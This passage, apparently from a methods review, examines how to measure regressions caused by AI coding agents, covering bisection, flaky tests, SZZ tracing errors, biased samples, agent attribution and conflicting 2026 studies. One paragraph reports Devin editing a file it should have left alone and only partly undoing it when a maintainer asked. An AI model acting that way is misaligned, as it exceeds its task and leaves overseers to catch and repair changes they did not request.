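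A binary search through $n$ suspect commits takes about $\log_2 n$ tests, which is 10 for 1,000 commits and 20 for a million. Most of the time goes to building each version. If a build and a test together take 15 minutes, searching 1,000 commits takes two and a half hours. In the study by Kondo and colleagues, Claude Code took 50 seconds and cost about $0.17 per run. Basic SZZ costs almost nothing.

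If the test in step 2 fails on every old version that had the feature, the behaviour was never right and the bug is not a regression. Tracing lacks this check, and SZZ may return a commit whether or not the bug is a regression. The check requires the same libraries for all the old versions, because a change in a library may otherwise make all of them fail today.

The search also assumes that the failure, once introduced, stayed until the bad commit. If someone fixed the bug and another commit brought it back, bisection finds one of the two commits that introduced it, and which one depends on where the midpoints fall.

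### Flaky tests and versions that do not build

Flaky tests do more harm in bisection than in an ordinary test run, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the commit history, and the search never returns to the other half.

*Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) ran test suites repeatedly on many old commits of several projects. One commit failed 5 of 30 identical runs. Suppose a test fails that often on good versions and a search includes five of them. The chance of at least one false failure is

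$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 60\%.$$

Counting a version as bad only if the test fails three times in a row reduces this to about 2%, provided the runs are independent and the real bug makes the test fail every time. Flakiness affected only 7 of 2,162 commits in that study, but it could be much more common in a project with many tests that depend on timing or a network.

*Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) notes that most flaky tests are false alarms, but that some reveal a real bug that appears only intermittently. For these bugs, the rule has to be reversed, so that a single failure marks a version as bad. If the bug shows up in one run out of six, each version in the search needs 26 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 1%.

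Old versions may also fail to build, or may lack a function that the test calls. A script that automates the search must handle these cases differently from a real failure. According to the manual page *git bisect*, exit code 125 makes Git skip the version, while almost any other code from 1 to 127 marks it as bad. A script that returns 1 when the build breaks will lead Git to the commit that broke the build instead of the one that introduced the bug.

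If a skipped commit introduced the bug, the search cannot pinpoint it. Suppose the test passes at commit 4 and fails at commit 9, and commits 5 to 8 do not build. Any commit from 5 to 9 could have introduced the bug, and further testing cannot narrow this down unless someone repairs the broken versions.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues left bisection out of AgentSZZ because it requires compiling and running the software. When a few versions do build, the evaluator can combine the two approaches by having an agent propose a commit and then running the test just before and just after it. This takes 2 builds instead of 10. If the test passes before the commit and fails after it, the evaluator has direct evidence of a regression. Otherwise, the evaluator can bisect the remaining candidate commits.

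## Errors that carry over from studies of software history

A mining study draws conclusions from the stored history of many software projects. To compare agents with people, such a study usually sorts past changes by author, finds later commits that fixed bugs, and traces each fix to the commit that introduced the bug. It then calculates the share of each group's changes that introduced a bug. Errors can occur at every step, and software engineers documented many of them years before coding agents existed.

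### Fixes that did not fix a bug

Many studies decide which commits are bug fixes by looking at the project's issue tracker, where each report has a type such as "bug" or "feature request". In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller checked 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects by hand and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were about something else, such as an improvement, a new feature or missing documentation. As a result, 39% of the files that a study would have marked as defective had never had a bug. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeated the check on 11,295 bug reports with linked commits, and in the median project 42.3% had the wrong type.

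These figures depend on what counts as a bug. Herzig and colleagues' rules classify a request as an improvement, not a bug, if it asks to replace a wasteful algorithm or to make an existing feature match its documentation. Some of those reports could describe regressions, if an earlier version did not have the problem.

When researchers mistake an improvement for a bug fix and trace it back to the code it changed, they wrongly conclude that whoever wrote that code introduced a bug. New features probably attract more improvements than settled code does, so the group that writes more new features will seem to introduce more bugs.

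The remedy is to read the reports, preferably without knowing who wrote the earlier change. Herzig and colleagues needed about four minutes per report, so checking 500 would take about 33 hours. In their study, a second person rechecked every report the first had reclassified, and the two agreed on 89% of them.

### Fixes mixed with unrelated edits

Developers often make unrelated changes in the same commit as a fix. In the invented shop, someone who repairs the discount rule might also rename a variable on a nearby line that an agent wrote correctly. SZZ traces every line the commit changed, so it also flags the agent's commit.

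Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label each of the 289,904 lines that developers changed in 3,498 bug-fixing commits. Only 17% to 32% of the changes repaired the bug. Most of the others were in tests, documentation and similar files. In production code alone, 66% to 87% of the changes repaired the bug. The labellers actively disagreed about roughly 11% of the lines.

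This error mostly counts against whoever wrote the code around the bug, which could be either group. It would make agents look worse if people tend to tidy agents' code while fixing something else. Excluding tests, documentation and formatting removes much of the problem. To address the rest, an evaluator can label the lines of a sample by hand, or use a tracing agent that reads the fix before deciding which lines matter.

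### How random errors hide a difference

Mislabelled and mixed fixes both lead a study to flag harmless changes. Even if this happens equally often to agents and people, it can almost completely hide a real difference between them.

Let $p$ be the share of a group's changes that introduced a bug, $s$ the share of those that the study flags, and $f$ the share of harmless changes that it flags by mistake. The rate that the study observes is

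$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose that 4.5% of agents' changes and 2.6% of people's changes introduced a bug, so the agents' rate is 1.73 times as high. If the study flags 60% of the changes that introduced a bug and 18% of the harmless ones, the observed rates are

$$0.60 \times 0.045 + 0.18 \times 0.955 \approx 19.9\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.60 \times 0.026 + 0.18 \times 0.974 \approx 19.1\%.$$

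The ratio has shrunk from 1.73 to 1.04. Other error rates give different results:

| Bug-introducing changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Agents | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 1.73 |
| 60% | 0% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.73 |
| 60% | 3% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 1.24 |
| 60% | 18% | 19.9% | 19.1% | 1.04 |
| 100% | 18% | 21.7% | 20.1% | 1.08 |

Missing some bugs at random lowers both rates but doesn't change the ratio between them. Flagging harmless changes as bugs does distort the ratio, and because nearly all changes are harmless, even a small error rate produces many false flags. A study that can reduce only one of these errors should therefore usually try to reduce false flags.

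The 60% matches the recall of basic SZZ in Risse and Böhme's test on Linux. The 18% is a pessimistic assumption. In the Linux test, about half of the commits that SZZ returned were correct, which at these bug rates would mean flagging only about 2% or 3% of harmless changes. But that test used genuine fixes labelled by Linux developers, and a study with many mislabelled fixes would do worse.

Label noise also increases the number of changes a study needs. With perfect labels, about 1,500 changes per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.5% and 2.6% at the usual 5% significance level. With noisy labels, the study would have to detect the difference between 19.9% and 19.1%, which would take about 39,000 changes per group. A study of a few thousand changes may therefore find "no significant difference" because of errors in the labels, even if the agents do differ.

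If a hand-checked sample gives good estimates of $s$ and $f$, one can solve the equation for the real rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

This correction is sensitive to small errors in $f$ when $f$ is large. If $f$ is really 18% but is estimated from the sample as 17%, the corrected rates are 6.7% and 4.9% instead of 4.5% and 2.6%.

Errors that affect the two groups differently can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose both groups introduce bugs in 3% of their changes, but the study flags 18% of agents' harmless changes and 15% of people's. The observed rates are then 19.3% for agents and 16.4% for people, so agents look 18% worse. Most of the remaining errors affect the two groups differently.

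### Bugs with no recorded fix

Many studies find bug fixes by looking for a bug number in the commit message, but developers often leave it out. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) could link 50% of the fixed bugs in the Apache web server to a commit this way, 31% in the programming environment Eclipse and 8% in OpenOffice.

The linked bugs were not a representative sample. In Apache, developers had linked 63% of the fixed minor bugs but only 15% of the fixed "blockers", the most severe category. Bird and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would handle serious bugs more carefully. In Eclipse, linked bugs were also closed by more experienced people, who had already closed a median of 457 other bugs, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs.

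This could bias a comparison with agents in either direction. An agent looks better if developers repair its mistakes without filing a report, because those bugs never enter the data, and worse if people who use agents keep tidier records. The data can't show which way the comparison is biased because, as Bird and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the traced commits are typical of all bug-introducing commits without knowing every fix, including the unlinked ones. The traced commits could include too many or too few written by agents.

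An evaluator can use weights to correct for properties of the bugs, such as severity. In Apache, each linked blocker would stand for about 6.7 fixed blockers (1 divided by 0.15), and each linked minor bug for about 1.6. This works only if linked bugs resemble unlinked bugs of the same severity. Otherwise, someone has to read a random sample of commits to find the missing fixes. Stricter rules for developers may not prevent biased links. *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes* (Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh, 2021) cites a study that found them even in a project with strict guidelines.

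### Fixes that tracing cannot follow

Rezk and colleagues use the term "ghost commits" for commits that SZZ cannot see. They counted three kinds in 14 Apache projects:

| Ghost commit | Range across projects | Median | Why SZZ misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix that only adds lines | 5.66–11.72% of fixes | 7.64% | There is no old line to trace |
| Commit that only removes lines | 1.05–4.60% of commits | 2.68% | It leaves no line for a later fix to trace back to |
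| Fix that loses all its candidates | 0.35–14.49% of fixes | 5.46% | Filters discard every commit that SZZ found |

The most common reason for a fix that only added lines was a missing check, for example for an empty value. SZZ therefore undercounts bugs caused by missing checks. This may make agents look more reliable than they are, because differences in how agents' code checked its input helped predict later failures in the experiment by Patel and colleagues. The second kind of ghost commit leads SZZ to undercount bugs from whichever group deletes more code, and there is little evidence on which group that is.

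The third kind could also favour agents. Suppose a user reports an issue on 1 May, an agent's patch for it breaks something on 3 May, and a developer repairs the damage on 10 May under the same issue number. A filter that discards every commit made after the report will discard the agent's patch. Unlike the original SZZ, a plain date filter makes no exception for earlier fixes. Rezk and colleagues found that the date filter was the most common reason for losing all candidates, and that follow-up fixes often shared an issue number with the original work.

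For fixes that only add lines, one proposed method follows the variables in the new lines to the code that uses or sets them, then traces that code. Its developers checked the results by hand and judged that 75.3% of the commits it found could have caused the bug, compared with 35.8% when they traced the surrounding block of code. The newer tracing agents don't need a deleted line. Whatever the method, a study should report how many fixes it could not trace.

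### Bugs that nobody has found yet

Censoring means missing a bug because observation stopped before someone found or fixed it. Suppose a fault enters a file in one release and developers fix it two releases later. Anyone who labels the data in between will record the file as clean. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021), a study of 19 Apache projects, points out that a bug discovered later can only change a label from "clean" to "defective".

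Agents' code is newer than most human code, so developers have had less time to find its bugs, and this censoring usually makes agents look better. Suppose 5% of each group's changes introduce a bug, and developers find half of these bugs within six months and 80% within two years. If the agents' changes are six months old and the human changes are two years old, the study will find bug rates of 2.5% for agents and 4% for humans. Censoring probably affects hidden regressions more than other bugs, because the tests that would have exposed them early don't exist.

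*On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) tested the simple remedy of dropping the most recent releases. This significantly improved the accuracy of programs that predict where bugs are. When those releases were kept, evaluations often failed to identify the best of these programs, and a comparison of agents could go wrong in the same way. A more direct remedy is to give every change the same follow-up period, for example by counting only bugs found within a year of the change and leaving out changes less than a year old, but the results then describe agents from at least a year ago.

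### Changes that reviewers rejected or repaired

Studies often include only merged pull requests, since a rejected change cannot cause a bug in the project. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. But the agents' merged work had been more strictly selected. The estimated chance of a merge ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code, compared with a merge rate of about 85% for people.

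Here is an invented example of what such a filter can do:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 100 |
| With a regression | 20 | 12 |
| Rejected | 40 | 15 |
| Rejected and with a regression | 14 | 4 |
| Regressions among merged pull requests | 6 of 60 (10%) | 8 of 85 (9.4%) |

Agents caused regressions in 20% of their submissions and people in 12%, yet the merged work looks almost equally safe.

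Reviewers also repair work before merging it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request in which Devin changed a file it should have left alone. The maintainer told it to undo the change, but it did so only partly, and the maintainer had to ask again before merging. A study of the merged version would miss the stray edit. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found human intervention in 15.4% of the merges it examined, so some of the code that studies credit to agents is partly human work.

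Merged work is the right sample for measuring how much damage reaches users after review. To measure how often the agent itself breaks working code, an evaluator should test the first version the agent submitted, whether or not the project accepted it. This still leaves out suggestions that a developer discarded before opening a pull request.

### Agents and people do different work

Adding a feature is probably riskier than correcting a typo, so a group's bug rate depends on what it works on. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that 43.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev, a large public dataset, add features, compared with 29.4% of people's. Suppose features introduce a bug 6% of the time and other work 2% of the time, whoever does it. Agents would then have a bug rate of 3.7% and people 3.2%. The agents' rate would be 17% higher only because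 they add features more often.

Whether an agent appears to produce more features or more fixes can depend on which records researchers examine. Devin opens pull requests and also commits code directly. Among its classified pull requests, 45% were features and 27% were fixes, while among its commits, 21% were features and 46% were fixes. The two samples came from different projects, but the gap is large.

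Comparing equal numbers of changes, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did, does not make two groups comparable, because the groups can still contain different kinds of work. Comparing changes of the same type and similar size within the same project is better. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) also compared pull requests only with others by the same agent, which removes differences between agents. But it could not account for how developers had prompted the agent, and changes to both application code and deployment infrastructure tended to involve more files. Only an experiment that assigns everyone the same tasks is certain to remove such differences.

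### Who wrote the change?

All these comparisons depend on researchers knowing which changes came from agents. Git records a name and email address for each commit, but many agents commit under the developer's name. When a project merges a pull request by "squashing" it, Git combines its commits into one, and the lines that named the agent may disappear. If a person and an agent both contributed, the combined commit doesn't show which of them introduced a bug.

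Khosravani and Mockus show how much this matters. They searched more than 180 million repositories, in snapshots from December 2024 to April 2026, for four kinds of trace:

- an account that belongs to the agent
- a signature in the commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code"
- a tag after the developer's name, such as "(aider)"
- a configuration file for the agent, which shows that a project set it up but not which changes it made

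In the October 2025 snapshot, 850,157 commits were attributed to Claude Code. Most studies of adoption rely on looking up an agent's account, which found only 28,154 of these commits, or 3.3%. The total is uncertain because some commits carry no trace of the agent and some matches are wrong. In hand-checked samples covering several agents, all account matches were correct, but only 75% of signature matches in that snapshot were. Even if a quarter of the Claude Code signature matches were false, account lookup would have found less than 5% of the genuine commits.

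Searching commits for an agent's name can also return false matches. Some programmers are called Claude, and an early search for "codex" matched commits that only mentioned a repository or data field of that name.

Khosravani and Mockus then compared their commits with the pull requests in AIDev:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
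| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex has by far the most pull requests and almost no commits, while Claude Code is nearly the reverse. The periods differ somewhat, but not enough to explain this contrast. Khosravani and Mockus attribute it to how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor often work through pull requests that projects squash, while Claude Code usually commits directly. For the same period, searching pull requests missed 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits. Of the 84,704 projects with Codex pull requests, the commit search found 37. Devin was an exception, with 3,657 projects in both sets. A study based on one kind of record therefore describes a particular set of agents, even if its title refers to "AI agents" in general.

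Undetected agent changes also contaminate the human group. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues treat a pull request as human if its author is not a bot and it has no recognised trace of an agent. They identify Codex by a branch name that begins with "codex/", so if a developer renames the branch, the agent's work is counted as human. Suppose agents introduce bugs in 6% of their changes and people in 3%, but a fifth of the "human" changes are really by agents. The measured human rate will be 3.6%, and the ratio of the agent rate to the human rate will fall from 2 to 1.67. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) reports that its own attribution method, which was 94% accurate in a manual check, is likely to cause the same kind of dilution.

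That calculation assumes the undetected changes are typical, which may not be true. For example, if developers remove the agent's signature after checking its work closely, agents would look worse than they are.

Researchers can identify agent-written code more reliably by combining several kinds of trace and by recovering the original commits of a squashed pull request where the hosting site still has them. For the human group, they can use code from before coding agents existed, but that code is older, so its bugs have had more time to surface. Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard line in every commit that says whether an agent took part, which would help future studies but not studies of existing code.

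### What a controlled benchmark removes

A controlled benchmark removes several of these errors because the evaluator gives every participant the same tasks on the same copy of the code, tests each patch directly, and records who wrote it. But benchmark tasks usually come from project histories, so some of the errors remain.

| Error in a mining study | In a controlled benchmark |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled fixes | Remains as faulty task descriptions, tests or reference answers |
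| Fixes mixed with unrelated edits | No longer misdirects tracing, but tests may demand the unrelated edits |
| Biased links between bugs and fixes | Remains if each task needs a linked issue |
| Fixes that tracing cannot follow | Disappears if tests detect the regressions directly |
| Censoring | Disappears for behaviour that the tests cover |
| Only merged work | Disappears for agents, but not for human reference patches |
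| Different tasks | Disappears |
| Hidden authors | Disappears |

The human reference patches in tasks in the style of SWE-bench come from pull requests that maintainers merged, often after review and revision. An agent's first attempt has not gone through the same selection, so comparing it with one of these patches is unfair. A fair comparison needs people to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, with their unreviewed work counted too.

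When Kondo and colleagues examined Claude Code's apparent failures, they found wrong labels even in a carefully built collection. If evaluators look for such errors only where an agent disagrees with the labels, their corrections will favour that agent, so they should also check some cases where the two agree.

Leaked answers are mainly a problem for benchmarks, because nobody in a mining study has to solve a task whose answer is already on record. Hiding the answer may not be enough, because other details can reveal it. In one case used by Kondo and colleagues, the developer apologised for introducing the bug, which narrows the search to that developer's commits. They removed such clues and also recorded everything that passed between Claude Code and its model, so that they could check where each answer first appeared.

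Even if a benchmark measures its own tasks perfectly, its results may not apply to other projects. Herzig et al. and Herbold et al. studied only Java projects, while Mazloomzadeh et al. studied only Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The original SWE-bench draws on 12 popular Python projects. None of these samples includes private company code.

Agents also do much of their work in new projects, whereas benchmarks mostly use mature ones. Khosravani and Mockus checked 28 projects that used the agent OpenHands and found that 19 had adopted it within 30 days of being created. A new project has little old behaviour to break, so a benchmark's regression rate may overstate how often agents currently break things across all their work, but be a better guide for a team that wants to use them on an established product. Evaluators can make it easier to judge where a rate applies by choosing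 projects at random from a stated population and reporting the results for new and old projects separately.

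## What tracing studies say about agents' code

Three groups of researchers have traced bug fixes back to changes by agents and by people, and their results seem to contradict each other. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's, or slightly less often. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents' commits came just before human bug fixes much less often than expected from the number of commits they made. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that agents' merged pull requests needed fixing more often than people's.

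| Study | Agents' changes | Comparison group | How it finds bugs | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 merged pull requests in Python projects | 2,275 merged human pull requests from the same projects and periods | Keywords in commit messages, then SZZ | Similar or slightly lower rate |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider | The agent's share of all commits in the same project | Keywords in human commits, then the previous commit to the same file | 0.33, 0.38 and 0.56 times the expected rate |
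| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 merged pull requests in popular projects | 4,063 merged human pull requests, compared within projects | Later pull requests that fix the change, each one checked | 1.62 times the odds of a fix within 30 days (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39) |

The differences in the first study are small. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues split each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and compared the share of pull requests that contained a bug-introducing commit. Agents had the lower share in all four parts, but only the difference in the last part was significant on its own (p = 0.021). Because all four differences are in the same direction, combining them gives a p-value below 0.01, assuming that the pull requests are independent.

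So chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but the method might. When Rosa and colleagues tested the same SZZ tool, it had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.39, so about three in five of the commits it identified as introducing a bug had not done so.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that the agents' rate fell between the second and third parts, and suggested that the agents or their reviewers had improved. But people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, which would produce the same fall.

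### What counts as a fix

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues were much stricter about what counts as a fix. For each merged pull request, they first looked for a candidate fix, which was a later pull request in the same project that merged within 30 days, had the label "fix" and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored shared edits to files such as changelogs, which almost every pull request touches. Of 4,505 agent pull requests they could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate.

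They then checked whether each candidate repaired the specific change made by the earlier pull request. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest from the titles, descriptions, commit messages and diffs. Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests still had a fix after this check. About four out of five pull requests with a candidate had no later pull request that fixed them.

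Keyword searches can misclassify commits. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) labelled 618 commits by hand and found that keyword rules agreed with these labels only moderately at best (kappa 0.38). Three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.71, about the same as the agreement between two people (0.68). The keyword rules counted one commit as a bug fix because its message began with "fix:", although it only changed the style of the code.

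These errors can create an apparent difference between agents and people. Under the keyword rules, developers seemed to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but this difference did not appear with any of the language models. After correcting for the models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the commits that modified existing code repaired a defect, whether that code came from Devin, other agents or people.

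Still, loose definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agents' odds of a candidate fix were 1.41 times the human odds before any checking (95% interval 1.19 to 1.68). Checking the candidates raised the ratio to 1.62, so the false candidates had narrowed the gap but not reversed it.

A researcher reviewed samples of the model's decisions and found that 27 of 30 fixes to agents' work were genuine, as were 27 of 30 fixes to people's work. Samples this small can't rule out a moderate difference between the two rates. If the true rates were 80% for agents and 95% for people, the odds ratio would fall from 1.62 to about 1.4.

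### Who makes the fix

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent made 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests, while people made 27.4% and other agents made 3.0%. People made 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests. A study that counts only human fixes will therefore miss most of the fixes to agents' work but few of the fixes to people's work.

This could be enough to reverse the result:

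| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Share of those fixes made by people | 27.4% | 89.1% |
| Merged pull requests with a verified fix by a person | about 1.0% | about 2.1% |

Agents' pull requests need fixing about 1.6 times as often as people's when all fixes are counted, but appear to need fixing half as often when only human fixes are counted. The second figure is rough, because the data on who made the fixes cover a longer period than the rates do. But it is close to the ratios of Khosravani and Mockus, who counted only human fixes, so the two studies may be compatible.

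Their ratio can also be low for reasons unrelated to bugs. Suppose an agent makes 30% of a project's commits. If human fixes landed on files at random, the agent would have made the previous commit to the same file for about 300 of every 1,000 fixes. If the actual number is 100, the ratio is 0.33. But the agent may work on the website while people work on the payment code. Human fixes to the payment code would then always follow human commits, even if the agent introduced many bugs on the website and repaired them itself. People also tend to edit the same file several times in a row, so a human fix will often follow a human commit regardless of who caused the bug.

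Khosravani and Mockus compared their shortcut with ordinary line tracing on 357 fixes. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person was responsible. This is weak evidence that the shortcut is accurate, because line tracing attributed responsibility to agents in only 1.1% of cases. A method that always attributed responsibility to a person would also have agreed with line tracing about 99% of the time.

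The paper's data also lack 15% to 46% of the later commits, so the previous commit on record is often not the actual previous commit. For this reason, the paper calls the result its weakest evidence on code quality. The analysis covers more than 60 million bug-fixing commits, but a large sample doesn't correct any of these biases.

They also compared how often someone reverted a commit, meaning that a later commit undid it. The results were mixed:

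| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted in the same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Counting reverts avoids having to guess which earlier commit a fix corrects. But developers also revert working commits, for example when they change their minds about a feature, and they fix many bugs without reverting anything.

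The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could be biased against agents because it counts a fix only if it arrives as a pull request. A developer who notices a mistake in their own work may commit a correction without opening a pull request, and the study would miss it. Agents such as Codex usually work through pull requests, so the study is more likely to count their corrections.

Review may also affect how often agents' code needs fixing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. If people's code gets more review, reviewers will catch more of its bugs before the merge. Agents' code would then really need more fixes after the merge, but partly because projects review it less.

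### Different agents, tasks and periods

The two studies also have almost no agents in common. Codex and Devin made 79% of the 4,505 pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed for 30 days, and Claude Code made only 63. Khosravani and Mockus calculated their ratios for Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider.

The agents were probably also doing different work from the people. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had a bug-fix keyword in the message, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. The other two studies both used the AIDev dataset, whose pull requests contain more new features. None of the three studies compared agents and people on the same kind of task.

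Pull requests that take more work seem much more likely to need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among agents' pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. If agents got somewhat longer or harder tasks than people did, this alone might account for much of the 1.62.

The follow-up periods also differ. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues stopped tracking changes after 30 days, and half of the fixes they found had arrived within the first week. Their study is good at finding mistakes that someone notices immediately, but a hidden regression may take months to surface. Nobody knows whether agents and people differ in the same way on hidden regressions as on mistakes that are noticed early.

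Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices can change a result. They followed 854,139 lines from merged pull requests and measured how soon someone changed them. They repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether each line or each pull request counted once, and whether they compared code across projects or only within them.

The results for Devin depended heavily on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when each line counted as independent evidence. But lines in the same project often change together, and once the researchers allowed for this, a difference remained in only 3 of the 22, no more than chance would produce. Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their data, and in each case a single choice could change the result.

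This doesn't mean that agents' code is as good as human code. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so the within-project comparison could have missed any difference smaller than threefold. Lines also change for many reasons besides bugs. An earlier study of the same code, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that developers did not change agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects, but this is weak evidence of how often the agents' code was wrong.

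Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the changes to agents' code, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents make most of the fixes. Both can be true because about three quarters of the commits that change existing code do not fix a defect.

### Measures that don't need a later fix

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining the code change directly. Ferdous and colleagues looked for breaking interface changes this way and found them about half as often in agents' file changes as in people's. The gap was widest for new features, where the rates were 2.89% for agents and 7.74% for people.

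One possible reason is that agents put more of their new features in new files, where there is no old interface to break. The human pull requests also contained an average of about 36 changes to Python files, compared with about 5 in the agents', so the two groups were probably not doing comparable work.

Two reviewers checked 94 of the changes the detector had flagged and agreed with it about 95% of the time. But the detector checks only the form of the code, so it would miss the patch that strips commas in the shop's `clean` function, because that patch leaves the function's name and parameter unchanged.

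Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools. They checked the files in each commit, before and after the change, with code checkers, programs that look for likely mistakes without running the code. They counted a new warning as an issue introduced by the commit if it concerned a line the commit had changed.

The researchers found 484,366 issues, and 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one. But 89.3% of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. Only 6.0% were correctness issues, which came from 1,650 commits (about 0.5% of the total). Most of the correctness issues were references to a variable that didn't exist.

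Some of these were real regressions. In Intel's librealsense project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script crashed. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

Checking the code before and after each commit is a good way to find out which commit caused a problem, but Liu and colleagues' version misses an important kind of regression, where a commit causes a problem in a line it didn't change. If an agent deletes a variable that another part of the file still uses, the checker will warn about the line that uses the variable. The agent didn't touch that line, so Liu and colleagues would not count the warning. A checker also doesn't test whether the program does what it is supposed to do, so it wouldn't flag `parse_tags` for returning one tag instead of two.

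Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. In a sample they checked by hand, about 14% of the reported issues were false alarms. The coding tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added more correctness and security issues than they removed. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

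Developers sometimes say in commit messages that an AI tool caused a bug. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched for such messages, for example "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot", and read all 914 matches. They combined these with interviews and shared conversations to compile a list of 87 types of problem. The list could help someone design tests, but it can't show how often AI tools cause bugs, because nobody knows how many similar bugs went unmentioned.

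The five main studies therefore all measure something other than regressions:

| Study | What it measures | A regression it would miss | Something else it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Changes to code that a later "fix" edited | A deleted check that the fix puts back | Improvements with "fix" in the message |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits just before a human fix to the same file | One that the agent repairs itself | Harmless commits that happened to come before a fix |
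| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that a later one repairs within 30 days | One that takes two months to surface, or whose fix is in another file | Bugs in new features |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Changes to the form of an interface | A wrong result from a function with the same interface | A renamed function that nobody uses |
| Liu and colleagues | New warnings from code checkers | A wrong result that triggers no warning | Untidy code that works |

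### Does less blame mean safer code?

One might conclude from the first two studies that agents' commits are safer than people's because tracing blames them less often. The full argument needs several premises:

1. Tracing studies blame agents' changes less often than people's.
2. The changes they blame usually did introduce a bug.
3. Developers and tracing methods are equally likely to catch a bug whether an agent or a person introduced it.
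4. Agents and people do equally risky work.
5. Therefore, agents' changes are less likely to introduce a bug.

The first premise holds for two of the three tracing studies. It fails for the one in which someone checked each fix.

The second is doubtful for any study that relies on keywords and basic SZZ. If false blame fell equally on both groups, it would only make them look more alike. But SZZ can blame a line only if a later commit edits it, so rarely edited code gets less false blame. Rahman and colleagues found that developers were about a third less likely to change Copilot's lines than human lines in the same projects at any given time. If the same is true of the code that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, the slightly lower rate they found for agents could reflect fewer edits rather than fewer bugs. But agents' code may also have been edited less because it had fewer bugs to fix.

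The third premise is false for a study that counts only human fixes. The calculation above suggests that counting only those fixes could, by itself, make the rate for agents appear lower when it is in fact higher.

Nobody has established the fourth premise. The mix of tasks also varies so much between agents that it's hard to say which group a correction would favour.

The argument therefore fails, but that doesn't show that agents are more dangerous. The best evidence that they are is the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, because they checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change. It gives some reason to think that agents' merged work in early 2025 needed more repairs than people's. But the lower end of its interval is only 1.10, so a modest difference in tasks or in how developers submit fixes could explain the gap.

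Even if agents' work needed more repairs, the extra ones might be for new features that never worked. The comparison found 74 agent pull requests and 95 human ones with a verified fix. Testing the affected behaviour just before and just after each of these 169 pull requests merged would show how many broke something that used to work. This would take much less work than the original study and would give the first direct comparison of regressions in this data.

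### Older agents with unknown training

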